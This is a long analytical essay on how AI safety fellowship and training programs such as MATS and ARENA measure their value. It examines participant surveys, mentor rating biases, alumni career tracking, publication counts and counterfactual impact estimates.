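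A larger problem is that every figure in the table compares a service with no service. Scholars estimated how much more they had accomplished than they would have without Research Management, but MATS had chosen between Research Management and Scholar Support. If Scholar Support would also have added 10%, scholars gained nothing from the change, though their mentors may have. Some scholars may even have been worse off. MATS had argued in summer that scholars hide problems from mentors, who help decide whether they progress, and that confidential coaching avoids this. It planned for research managers to share information only with a scholar's consent, which reduces the risk that scholars would hide problems from them too. Still, if a few scholars did hide serious problems, the average rating would hardly change.

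MATS asked about one alternative to research managers, help from mentors. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentors would have stepped in and provided better support than the research managers did, and 57% of mentors said they would probably not have spent the extra time. This is fairly good evidence that most of the research managers' work would otherwise not have been done, although Scholar Support might have covered some of it.

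The equivalent grants totaled about $96,000 for scholars and $88,000 for mentors. MATS did not compare these totals with the cost of the service. If a research manager costs $150,000 a year including overheads, the combined $184,000 would pay for about six of them for ten weeks. Rocket and colleagues planned to hire three or four more for summer 2024, citing the needs that scholars and mentors had shown. The additional managers might not be worth their cost, even if the existing ones were.

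### Total and marginal value

The equivalent grants measure in money what economists call the total value of all the meetings someone had. Whether to hire another manager depends on marginal value, which is the difference that slightly more or less meeting time would make. The invented example below shows how a fellow's benefit from each kind of help, in arbitrary units, depends on the hours received each week.

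| Hours a week | Total value of mentor's time | Total value of research manager's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 |

Suppose the fellow now gets two hours a week with the mentor and one with the research manager. The fellow will say the mentor is more valuable if asked, because the mentor's two hours are worth 16 units and the manager's one hour is worth 5. But a third hour with the mentor would add only 2 units, while a second hour with the manager would add 3, so the organizers should pay for more of the manager's time, especially as it probably costs less. If they had to cut an hour instead, they should cut the manager's, because that would lose 5 units rather than the 6 lost by cutting an hour with the mentor.

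Surveys that ask people to name the most valuable part of a program show, at best, which part has the most total value. In winter 2023-24, 38% of scholars called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others named their peers. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 72% of respondents considered mentorship the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Peers may have ranked higher in the second survey because it covered different cohorts, but the wording may also have mattered. Mentors vary a great deal, and those who helped alumni least generally had little time or experience. A good mentor can therefore be the best thing about MATS for many scholars, even if more scholars benefit substantially from their peers.

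Neither result justifies giving scholars more hours with their mentors or enlarging the cohort. A scholar may benefit greatly from peers, but mostly from the ten people at nearby desks. The places that MATS gained by cutting the stipend would then add little to what the other scholars learn from each other.

The ratings don't show what would happen if MATS removed an element, because people find substitutes. One winter scholar whose mentor was barely involved rated the mentorship as adding little or no value, but reported getting enough guidance from another scholar and a research manager, whose help mattered more because the mentor's was missing. If MATS removed mentors altogether, it would probably lose many of the peers too, since people apply to work with particular mentors.

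Ratings of relative value can also fail to show an improvement. MATS moved to a new campus in Berkeley for winter 2023-24, but scholars did not consider their office noticeably more important than alumni had considered theirs. MATS pointed out that the office might still have improved, because scholars were rating its value relative to other parts of the program, which MATS believed had also improved.

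MATS got a more useful answer when it asked about quantity. That winter it ran seven weekly discussions on AI safety strategy, and the median scholar attended four. When MATS asked how many there should have been, 51% of scholars wanted fewer and another 5.7% wanted many fewer. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in for future cohorts. The scholars were judging a small change to something they had experienced, and they knew how much time the discussions took. One estimated about half a day each, including the reading, as research deadlines approached.

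Survey answers about how much of something people want are less informative when someone else pays for it. After ARENA 6.0, eight of the 27 participants said the course was too short and one said it was too long. ARENA kept it at five weeks. A longer course would have given participants more free teaching, meals and accommodation, but left ARENA with less money for other people's places. ARENA could test how much participants want an extra week by asking whether they would choose it over a cash payment equal to its cost.

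## What do mentors' ratings of fellows measure?

Fellows can judge whether a program suited them, but people new to research often can't tell whether their own work is good. MATS therefore also asks the fellows' mentors to judge the work, since they know the subject and have followed the project. Employers rely on the same kind of judgment. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, organizations with few senior staff to train newcomers give most weight to having worked with an applicant or to a trusted colleague's endorsement.

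Mentors see much, but not all, of a fellow's work. In winter 2023-24, the median scholar reported two hours of contact with their mentor each week, or about 20 hours over the program. In summer 2023, about half of the scholars said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project. These mentors can judge a scholar's ideas and results but have to guess how carefully the scholar wrote the code.

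### Why mentors are not neutral

MATS mentors usually choose their own fellows, so when they give a low rating, they are partly admitting that they chose badly. In 1988, the management researcher David Schoorman found that supervisors who had favored hiring an employee later rated that employee more highly than supervisors who had no part in the decision. Supervisors who had opposed the hire gave lower ratings.

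Mentors also share the credit for a project, which often grows out of their own research and may carry their name. Mentors' endorsements were also one of the main considerations when MATS decided which of its summer 2023 scholars could stay for the extension phase. A scholar could lose several months of support because of a harsh opinion, and the mentor could lose a collaborator.

Doctors who supervise medical students face a similar conflict. *Variability and dimensionality of students' and supervisors' mini-CEX scores*, a study of students on clinical placements, found that supervisors' scores clustered near the top of the scale even more than the students' self-ratings did. Scores vary much more in simulated examinations, where the assessor has no working relationship with the student. The study's explanation is that supervisors who have to both coach and judge students usually choose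 the coaching role.

*Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* (McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) measured this generosity in a setting quite close to a research fellowship. It covered 399 medical students in Edinburgh, who had each spent eight weeks on a supervised project. The supervisor and a second marker who did not know the student both graded the written report using the same form. On average, supervisors' grades were higher by 0.42 of a step, where one step is the difference between an A and an A-minus. This bias was small, and the larger problem was that the two markers often disagreed about which reports were good, with a correlation of only 0.28 between their grades.

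### What does a 7 mean?

Mentors in the summer 2023 program rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of scholars, which Rocket and colleagues reported as a main finding. A commenter asked how many scholars had received a 9 or 10. The commenter pointed out that people often treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result might mean that 6% of scholars had failed rather than that 94% had succeeded.

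A member of the MATS team replied that the form defined the scale. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research stopped, a 5 meant the mentor was undecided, and a 1 meant stopping would be fine. Mentors gave a 10 to 18% of the projects and a 9 to another 28%. Another commenter doubted that the definitions helped much, because people tend to give generous scores anyway.

A MATS mentor then joined the discussion and said they had given "a bunch of 7s and 8s" to people they were excited about, and had felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless the scholar had obviously earned it. A threshold of 7 was about right for this mentor, but too low for a mentor who gives a 7 to avoid hurting someone's feelings. The Net Promoter Score for the same question, +38, has the opposite problem, because it counts this mentor's enthusiastic 7s and 8s as neutral.

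Some mentors also rate more generously than others, so a fellow with an 8 from a strict mentor may be stronger than one with a 9 from a generous mentor. The summer retrospective acknowledged that mentors have their own standards. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of research on how managers assess staff, cites a finding that about a third of the variation in ratings came from the raters' own peculiarities.

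Organizers can sometimes correct for this by comparing each rating with the same mentor's average. That works for a teacher with 30 students, but MATS now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in a cohort, so many mentors have only one or two fellows to compare. When a mentor has a single fellow, that fellow's rating is the mentor's average, so the difference is always zero.

In winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors a more useful question, which was what each scholar could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors assessed 56 scholars and thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 could found a safety organization. These answers distinguish between scholars better than an average enthusiasm rating of 8.1 does. MATS can only partly check them against what the scholars went on to do, because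 someone who never founds an organization may not have wanted to.

Mentors rated scholars' skills only once that winter, halfway through the program, so their ratings, like the marks for research plans and talks, don't measure how much a scholar learned.

### Can mentors judge motives?

Before its career fair that winter, MATS asked scholars which organizations they wanted there, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter on the retrospective wondered what this implied about the program's culture. The MATS team conceded that money and status might attract some scholars, but pointed to mentors' ratings of scholars' "value alignment", or commitment to reducing the risks of AI. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars received at least a 6. A 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated by the cause but might drop it if it became too inconvenient.

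Another commenter was not reassured, because many of the mentors worked at or closely with the same AI companies. MATS was therefore asking people who had taken this career path whether others were taking it for good reasons.

MATS replied that the average mentor at one of these companies had rated their scholars at 7.3 and given 78% of them a 6 or higher, compared with 8.0 and 90% for other mentors. Of the scholars with a 5 or lower, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of the rest. MATS suggested that company mentors judged commitment more strictly, or that their scholars were less committed, and thought both were probably true. The commenter thought the second explanation was much more likely, and guessed that company mentors would prove less discerning than other mentors after allowing for the difference in scholars' commitment.

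The breakdown is evidence against the idea that company mentors approve of everyone's motives, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations, because each group of mentors rated different scholars. The numbers are also small. If mentors rated about 55 scholars, about eight got a 5 or lower, and 63% of eight is five people. To find out which group of mentors was stricter, MATS could have the same interviewers assess scholars from both groups without knowing who mentored them. Even then, the interviewers would be judging what scholars say about their motives, and ambitious applicants to a safety program know what they ought to say.

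### Four ratings or one?

More recently, MATS has had mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of the May 2026 analysis of MATS selection data, defines the mentor composite as the average of these four ratings. Another part, *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, examines whether mentors distinguish between the four dimensions.

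It uses principal component analysis, a method for finding how many separate patterns a set of measurements contains. With two ratings, each fellow can be plotted as a point, with domain skill on one axis and research execution on the other. If fellows who score high on one also score high on the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is the longest direction at right angles to it. With four ratings there are four such directions, and the method calculates the share of the variance (the total variation between fellows) along each.

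| Cohort | Fellows | First component | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, summer 2024 | 95 | 62% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 7.0, winter 2024-25 | 76 | 60% | 23% | 9% | 7% |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 106 | 66% | 22% | 7% | 5% |
| 9.0, winter 2026 | 93 | 69% | 21% | 6% | 4% |

If the four ratings had nothing to do with one another, each component would have about 25%. If every mentor gave a fellow the same score four times, the first would have 100%. The four ratings contribute almost equally to the first component, so it is nearly the same thing as the composite. In that case its share depends on the typical correlation r between any two ratings:

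share of the first component ≈ (1 + 3r) / 4

Shares of 60% to 69% therefore imply correlations of roughly 0.47 to 0.59. Mentors who rate a fellow's technical skill highly tend to rate the fellow's commitment highly too, but there are many exceptions.

The analysis reasonably concludes that mentors mainly rate a single overall quality. But its written summary puts the first component at 60-80% and the second at about 10-15%, and warns against reading much into the second, while its table shows the second at 21-23% in all four cohorts. If the ratings reflected only one overall quality plus random error, the other three components would each have about 10-13%. A second component this large in every cohort is very unlikely to be chance.

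The analysis does not show which ratings the second component contrasts. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, another part of the same work, offers one hint. In cohort 8.0, fellows' scores on a coding test had a correlation of −0.08 with research execution but −0.33 with mission alignment, so mentors may well be separating technical ability from commitment to safety, at least to some extent.

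That would matter for how MATS uses the composite. A fellow with 9s for skill and execution and 6s for knowledge and mission has a composite of 7.5, and so does a fellow with those scores reversed. Someone who worries that the program attracts able people with little interest in safety would care which kind of fellow MATS was selecting.

### Halo or general ability?

Two things could explain why the four ratings rise and fall together. One is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgments of their particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely related than the qualities themselves could plausibly be. A mentor whose project went well might likewise credit the fellow with more knowledge and dedication than the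 mentor had observed.

The other explanation is that the qualities are actually correlated. Fellows who care about AI safety read more about it, and people who learn quickly pick up both the technical methods and the arguments. The analysis describes the halo effect as "real and consistent across cohorts", but its only evidence is that the ratings are correlated, which they would also be if the qualities themselves were.

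Organizers need to know which explanation is right if they want to judge a design choice by ratings on a single dimension. Suppose MATS improved its discussions of AI safety strategy and wanted to see whether fellows learned more. If mentors rate safety knowledge largely from a general impression, a fellow could learn a great deal without the rating changing much. The rating could also rise because something else improved, such as computing resources that made projects go more smoothly.

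Ratings can also be closely correlated across questions without identifying the best people. Yukawa, Gansky and colleagues (2020), in *A new Mentor Evaluation Tool*, had 158 trainees and junior staff at a Californian medical university rate their mentors on 13 questions. A single component explained 70% of the variance, and the questionnaire was highly consistent by the usual statistical standard. Yet mentors who had won or been nominated for a mentoring award averaged 2.7 on a scale from −3 to +3, while randomly chosen mentors averaged 2.6. The mentors had suggested which mentees to ask, which probably raised both groups' scores.

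### How to tell them apart

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate real connections between qualities from those created by how the qualities are measured. To apply it, MATS would have two people rate each fellow without conferring, then compare one person's rating of domain skill with the other's rating of mission alignment. The first person's general impression of a fellow can't affect the second person's ratings. If halo explained most of the link between the two qualities, a correlation of around 0.5 within one mentor's ratings would fall close to zero across the two people. If skilled fellows really were more committed, the correlation would fall only as much as ordinary disagreement between raters would lower it.

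The Edinburgh marks allow a partial version of this test, because supervisors graded both the student's conduct of the project and the written report. Those two grades had a correlation of 0.75, far higher than the 0.28 between the supervisor's and second marker's grades for the same report. A strong halo effect would produce this gap, but students who run a project well probably do write better reports, and hurried second markers would lower the 0.28. McKinstry and colleagues concluded that there was no halo effect because they found no significant influence of one grade on the other in a regression, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out an influence.

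MATS may already have some of the data it needs. A few of its fellows, perhaps many, received more than one evaluation, and the May 2026 analysis averaged these into one score per fellow. Comparing each fellow's evaluations would have been more informative, though imperfect, because two mentors on one project talk to each other and can form the same mistaken impression. The nursing review describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well, but their ratings still showed leniency and halo effects.

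MATS could avoid that problem with blind review, by removing the names from fellows' finished papers and having at least two researchers from outside the project grade each one. Reviewers who have never met a fellow can't be influenced by the fellow's charm or by gratitude for help with the mentor's research. But their grades would also reflect the mentor's original idea and perhaps the mentor's rewriting, and they could not assess mission alignment. One reviewer would not be enough, because reviewers can disagree about which papers are good. In 2014, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

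### Why research-plan scores disagree with mentors

MATS already collects one outside opinion of fellows by having reviewers score the research plan each fellow writes during the program. The plan explains which risk from AI the fellow's work addresses and how the work would help. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, a May 2026 analysis, compares these scores with the mentor composite and with fellows' later publications. It calculates the correlations from fellows' ranks within each cohort because MATS changed the scoring rules.

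| Cohort | With mentor composite | With having published anything | With number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, winter 2024-25 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0, winter 2026 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correlations with publication are practically zero. The analysis describes them as "generally positive", but both are negative for cohort 8.0. It was also too early to tell for cohort 9.0. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that only 14% of that cohort's fellows had a publication by then.

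The link with mentors' ratings is weak too, and according to the analysis, it declined from cohort to cohort. The cohorts had only 72, 98 and 86 fellows, so the decline could easily be chance. Across all three, the estimated correlation is about 0.13, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.25.

One reason for such a low figure may be that both scores contain a lot of random error. Errors in either measure weaken the correlation between them:

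observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the correlation between two people's scores for the same thing. Nobody has published it for MATS's mentors or plan reviewers. If it were 0.28 for both groups, as it was for the markers in Edinburgh, mentors' ratings and reviewers' scores would correlate at only 0.28 even if both groups were judging exactly the same quality. The correlation of 0.23 in cohort 7.0 would then be close to the highest possible.

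Mentors and reviewers probably judge different qualities. Reviewers read an argument for why the research matters, while mentors see whether the experiments work. In summer 2023, scholars lost the most points on the parts of the plan about risks and how the research would reduce them. Some scholars who already had funding neglected the plan, and some mentors told their scholars to work on their research instead, so a strong researcher could easily get a poor score.

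The weak correlations show that MATS can't use plan scores and mentors' ratings interchangeably. They don't show that either is worthless, or which is closer to the truth. The analysis recommends mentors' ratings as the "cleaner instrument" for finding out who did well, but the comparison doesn't support that preference, because the correlations would also be weak if the mentors were biased and the reviewers accurate. Outsiders can also be wrong because they see less. In *Evaluating the Quality of Social Work Supervision in UK Children's Services*, researchers who scored supervisors from audio recordings suspected a halo effect in the social workers' own ratings. But they admitted that their scoring system might be at fault and that the social workers could judge the relationship more fully.

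A third measure, such as blind review of the finished work, would help MATS decide how much to trust each of the other two. Fellows' later careers would be less suitable because they are not independent of what mentors think. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 respondents listed a reference from their mentor among the ways the program had helped them. A mentor who rates a fellow highly will usually write a warmer reference, so the fellow may get a better job even if the rating was wrong.

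## What does tracking alumni careers and publications show?

A fellow getting a job is better evidence of a program's success than a good rating on the last day, although a warm reference can help the fellow get that job. Organizers can track alumni by asking them or by checking LinkedIn, personal websites and lists of papers.

### Asking alumni and looking them up

Alumni can report things that rarely appear on a public profile, such as whether a job at an AI company involves any safety work, whether an independent researcher has funding, and how many applications failed. But many alumni don't answer surveys, and those who do may be doing better than the rest, since someone with a new job at a safety organization is probably happier to share news and more likely to still read the program's messages.

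Looking up alumni covers those who ignore surveys but misses those without a public profile. The evaluator has to judge from a job title whether the work counts as AI safety. Profiles also go out of date, perhaps most often when someone has lost a job and not yet found another.

In early 2026, a quantum physics summer school at the University of Waterloo in Canada tried tracking its alumni through both public information and a survey. Donohue, Laforest and colleagues (2026) report in *USEQIP* that they found public information on 320 of the 387 alumni (83%), but only 36 of the 198 they surveyed answered. From the public information, they classed 77 alumni as working in the quantum field and 114 as graduate students in it. Those 191 people make up 49% of all alumni, or 66% excluding alumni they could not find and those still studying for a first degree.

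Among survey respondents who had finished their degrees, 55% said they had stayed in the field. This is lower than the 66% figure, even though non-response would normally raise a survey result. The survey covered only alumni from 2018 onwards, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as quantum. Another 27% said they worked in a neighboring field, and someone reading their profiles might have classified some of them differently.

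### What 72 answers reveal about 157 alumni

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It received 72 responses, from 46% of alumni. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Around 35 had jobs or internships in alignment, and 21 were doing independent research. During or since the program, 68% of respondents had published alignment research.

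The survey contains nothing about the other 85 alumni. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be at its lowest, and if all of them did, it would be at its highest:

- lowest possible share = 56 / 157 = 36%
- highest possible share = (56 + 85) / 157 = 90%

The same calculation works for MATS's other results.

| Outcome in the 2024 survey | Respondents | Share of respondents | Possible share of all 157 alumni |
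|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work, including independent research | 56 | 78% | 36% to 90% |
| Alignment work, excluding independent research | 35 | 49% | 22% to 76% |
| Published alignment research | 49 | 68% | 31% to 85% |
| Work on making AI more capable | 1 | 1.4% | 1% to 55% |

Each range is 54 points wide because 54% of alumni did not answer. A bigger program with the same response rate would not narrow them. If 720 of 1,570 alumni had answered in the same proportions, the ranges would be identical. The usual margin of error, about 10 points either side of the 78%, is much narrower, but it accounts only for chance and assumes that the alumni who answered are otherwise like those who didn't.

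Neither extreme is plausible. If the missing alumni were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the overall share would be about 57%, which would still be a good result for a young field with few jobs. But the survey can't show whether 57% is closer to the truth than 78%.

MATS knew the survey was incomplete. When a reader asked how many alumni had joined the leading AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, since that was usually public.

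### Where the 80% comes from

In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. The figure comes from looking alumni up online, not from the 2024 survey, which gave a similar figure of 78%. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, described the method in a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. MATS searched for LinkedIn profiles or personal websites of the 292 alumni who had finished before 2025. It found 242 of these alumni and judged that 193 of those it found, or 80%, worked on AI safety.

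MATS could not find 50 people, so the true share of these alumni who were in the field could be anywhere from 66% to 83%. That range is about a third as wide as the one from the 2024 survey. The range does not account for mistakes in classifying people, though. MATS judged its own alumni from their profiles, and an outsider might have been stricter about which jobs to count.

The wording of the claim has also become looser. MATS's advertisement for its winter 2026 cohort limited the 80% figure to alumni "who graduated before 2025", as did one of its advertisements for summer 2026. The summer 2026 call mentioned above dropped that limit and put the 80% beside a total of 446 fellows, about 154 of whom finished too late for MATS to have included them in the 80% figure.

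The limit was justified because counting researchers whom MATS still supported would raise the percentage without showing that anyone else wanted to employ them. When MATS advertised the next cohort, 75 of the 98 researchers in the summer 2025 cohort were continuing into the extension, working on AI safety with MATS's support.

Even an exact figure would not be MATS's impact, because some of these alumni would have entered the field without it.

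### The 2025 survey and its summary

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. If MATS sent the survey to all 446 fellows, about 28% replied, so the percentage of all fellows who would give a particular answer could fall anywhere within a 72-point range, depending on how the others would have answered. The May 2026 analysis of MATS data tabulates responses from the 106 respondents whose last phase was 4.0 or later, and warns that respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni.

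Publications offer a check on that warning, because the analysis also has a separate table of MATS alumni's publications that covers most fellows in recent cohorts. About 74% of survey respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts, including their extensions, reported a publication. In the table, the figure for the same cohorts is 76%, although it includes papers from several months after the survey. Respondents in these two cohorts therefore don't seem to have published much more than the other fellows. The fifth cohort fits the warning better, because all ten respondents had published, compared with 65% of the 51 people in the table.

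The survey's employment figures are much harder to believe. According to the written summary, 50-80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organizations, but the table shows 83% to 100% for every phase and about 95% overall. The table also places about 81% of respondents at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI. Someone on a lab's safety team could belong to both groups. But the table puts all 18 respondents from phase 8.1 at frontier labs, and that phase is the extension of a program that was still running that summer. The column probably records something other than people's current employer, and neither percentage is safe to use as a placement rate.

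The analysis also treats a blank answer as a "no", so someone who skipped the question about funding counts as not having received any. In the results, 22% of respondents from 8.1 appear to have received funding after MATS, but the real share could be higher.

The survey also asked how MATS had helped. The summary concludes that connections and a stronger résumé dominate the answers, and that alumni named skills less often. The table has a different order:

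| How MATS helped | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill comes first with 32 mentions, but its lead of two over the résumé means little. The résumé, connections and references together have 75 mentions, but that total is weak support for the summary, because alumni could name several kinds of help and the list had three options for reputation and contacts and only one for skill. When MATS asked alumni in 2024 how it had helped them in hiring rounds, skill also came first, at 49%, ahead of credentials that employers recognize, at 38%. The 2025 survey gives no reason to replace technical workshops with networking events, though an organizer who read only its summary might do so.

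### What counts as success?

How MATS defines alignment work can matter as much as its response rate. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were in alignment work, or 49% if independent research is excluded. Some independent researchers have grants and a clear plan, while others are between jobs. One respondent had spent years applying for safety positions and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

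MATS's follow-up of its 5.1 extension phase, which ended in July 2024, separates these outcomes better. About five months later, 18 of the 36 scholars responded. MATS reports that 61% of them were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, one had co-founded a safety organization and three had no paid position. MATS gives both 6% and about 17% as the share who had joined established organizations. The second figure is probably right, because it equals three people, and adding them and one person retraining in industry to the other groups gives 18.

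The success rate for the same 18 people is therefore 83% if any safety-related work counts, 61% if only full-time safety work counts, and about 22% if only a job at an established or new organization counts. MATS describes the 61% as a share of scholars, but half of the cohort did not answer, so the true figure could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

MATS called the three unemployed alumni a partial failure of how it prepares people to leave the program, and planned more career coaching. Most alumni had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. A placement rate would not have shown this, because a scholar who wanted a lab job and ended up researching alone counts as a success.

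MATS generally counts safety roles at AI companies as alignment work, although some object to this. AI Safety Camp, for example, objects to jobs at OpenAI. Some jobs are also hard to classify. In the 2024 survey, one of the alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities described the job to MATS as "Alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model.

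MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected the figure to 1.4%. It had originally counted five people, but two had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two more had answered too late for its statistics. The correction is reasonable, but the new figure represents only one person. MATS calculated that including the two late respondents would give 4.1%, but rejected that figure because it would have left out other alumni who had also answered late.

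The main question in counting publications is whether to include forum posts. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication in the 2024 survey, at 45%. In the 5.1 follow-up, 75% of scholars had published "in some form", which could mean a conference paper, a forum post or a body of code. MATS writes in one place that 57% of those who had published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all scholars. Elsewhere it writes that 57% of the whole cohort had a peer-reviewed paper. In the 2025 survey, about 64% of respondents reported a publication of some kind, but only 33% reported a paper at a top conference.

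A forum post can be more useful to other safety researchers than a conference paper, so the stricter definition isn't necessarily better. But a change that encouraged fellows to write for conferences instead of LessWrong could raise the publication rate under the stricter definition and lower it under the looser one. Organizers who hadn't already chosen a definition could then report whichever rate went up.

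Publication and citation totals can be compiled without deciding who counts as a success, but they are even less useful for judging design. MATS listed more than 115 papers and 5,200 citations in its advertisement for winter 2026, and more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations in its summer 2026 call. Both totals would have kept growing even if the latest cohort had been the worst so far, because old papers stay on the list and continue to collect citations.

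### How long after the program?

ARENA asks participants about their careers on the last day of the course. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 in June 2026, six had jobs that they had lined up before the course, a placement rate of 23%. Of the other 20, ARENA reports that six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one intended to work in a neighboring field. Of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0, which ended in February 2026, ARENA reports that four were in hiring processes, 24 were applying or planning to apply, and one worked on alignment part-time and did not plan to go full-time.

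These are mostly intentions. Applying for jobs is weak evidence of who will get one, and ARENA itself describes the job market as highly competitive. The difference between no confirmed jobs in 7.0 and six in 8.0 doesn't show that the course improved either, because eight participants in 8.0 arrived from safety jobs or fellowships, while ARENA listed only three safety researchers among those in 7.0. ARENA could learn more by contacting the 7.0 participants again, since they have now had ten months to find work.

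Differences in how long alumni have had to publish can outweigh all other influences on publication rates. The May 2026 analysis finds that 62% of people whose last phase was 6.0, in summer 2024, had published, compared with 14% for 9.0, in winter 2026. It correctly attributes most of the gap to time, since the first group had had about two years to publish and the second had had at most about six months.

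The comparison has another flaw. The 6.0 figure leaves out everyone who continued into the 6.1 extension, while the 9.0 figure covers nearly the whole cohort, because the analysis has no separate row for its extension. Adding each main phase to its extension makes the cohorts more comparable:

| Cohort, including extension | Main phase | People | Had published by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Winter 2023-24 | 51 | 65% |
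| 6 | Summer 2024 | 75 | 76% |
| 7 | Winter 2024-25 | 73 | 77% |
| 8 | Summer 2025 | 96 | 59% |
| 9 | Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% |

The true gap between the sixth and ninth cohorts is therefore 62 points rather than 48. Time to publish can't explain the whole table, since the fifth cohort had the most time but is behind the next two. That cohort had only 51 people, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that MATS got better at choosing fellows or helping them publish.

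Organizers can account for differences in elapsed time by comparing cohorts at the same age. Suppose 10 of 50 fellows in an older cohort publish within six months and 20 more do so within a year. A newer cohort is only six months old, and 15 of its 50 fellows have published. A count today would give 60% for the older cohort and 30% for the newer one. But the older cohort had only 20% at six months, so the newer one is ahead. To make this comparison, MATS would need the date of each publication as well as the number.

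Careers also need to be measured at a fixed time after the fellowship because, while a paper stays published, someone who takes a safety job in the first year may leave the field in the third. A program that asks what alumni are doing "now" groups people who have just entered the field with people who have stayed for years.

### What to decide before tracking anyone

Most of these choices are easy to make before the results are in, and hard to make fairly afterwards. A program could write down rules such as these when a cohort begins:

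| Decision | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Whom to follow | Everyone who started, including people who left early |
| When to check | 6, 12 and 24 months after the main phase, for every cohort |
| Which jobs to separate | Safety organizations, safety teams at AI companies, other work at AI companies, doctoral research, funded and unfunded independent research, work outside the field, no work |
| Which publications to separate | Peer-reviewed papers, other papers, forum posts, code |
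| Where to look | Public profiles first, then a short message to anyone whose profile is missing, old or unclear |
| Who classifies | Two people working separately, who don't know which cohort each person was in |
| What to do about missing people | Report them as unknown and publish the bounds |
| What would count as a poor result | A figure below which the organizers will change something |

Reporting each job category separately lets readers who disagree about whether working at OpenAI or doing independent research counts as success calculate their own success rate. The two people classifying alumni should also report how often they disagreed, since a program can't detect a five-percentage-point improvement if its staff disagree about 10% of cases.

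Combining the two methods would take little work. If MATS had looked up the 85 alumni who didn't answer its 2024 survey, found 70 of them and learned that 50 worked on alignment, the possible range for the share of all 157 alumni working on alignment would have narrowed from 36-90% to 68-77%. MATS could then have decided whether to keep looking for the last 15 people.

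## How is a program's counterfactual impact estimated?

Even if organizers knew where all their alumni worked, they would not know how many the program had brought into AI safety. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited what 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, had published. None had published results that compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part, and every program that mentioned a counterfactual had asked participants to estimate it.

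### Asking participants

MATS asked its winter 2023-24 scholars what they would have done that winter without the program. Many mentioned technical jobs outside AI safety, coursework or independent research. Eight said they would have done alignment research with a mentor somewhere else, and seven of those eight were students.

The question covers a single winter, so the answers can't show whether MATS brought someone into the field or only got them there sooner. An engineer who would have stayed at a technology company that winter might have joined a safety team the following autumn, or might never have left. The engineer's answer would be the same either way, but MATS would have gained the field a few months of work in the first case and perhaps a whole career in the second.

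In its 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programs, MATS asked whether particular results would have happened without the program. It reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Only 68% of respondents (49 people) had published anything, so the 78% is presumably a share of that group, or about 38 people.

MATS merged the answers "possibly" and "probably", which removed most of the information in them. If "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not have existed without MATS, and "probably" means 75%, then between about 10 and 29 of the 38 alumni owe their publication to MATS, depending on how many gave each answer. MATS must have the separate counts, and publishing them would narrow this range. "Possibly" is also very easy to agree with, since almost any paper might not have happened if its author had spent the year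 differently.

Alumni could also choose several answers. One who had organized two conferences answered that probably neither would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The answers may refer to different conferences, but responses like these can't be added up. Of alumni's answers about publications, 10% were for a gain of more than six months and 14% for a gain of one to six months.

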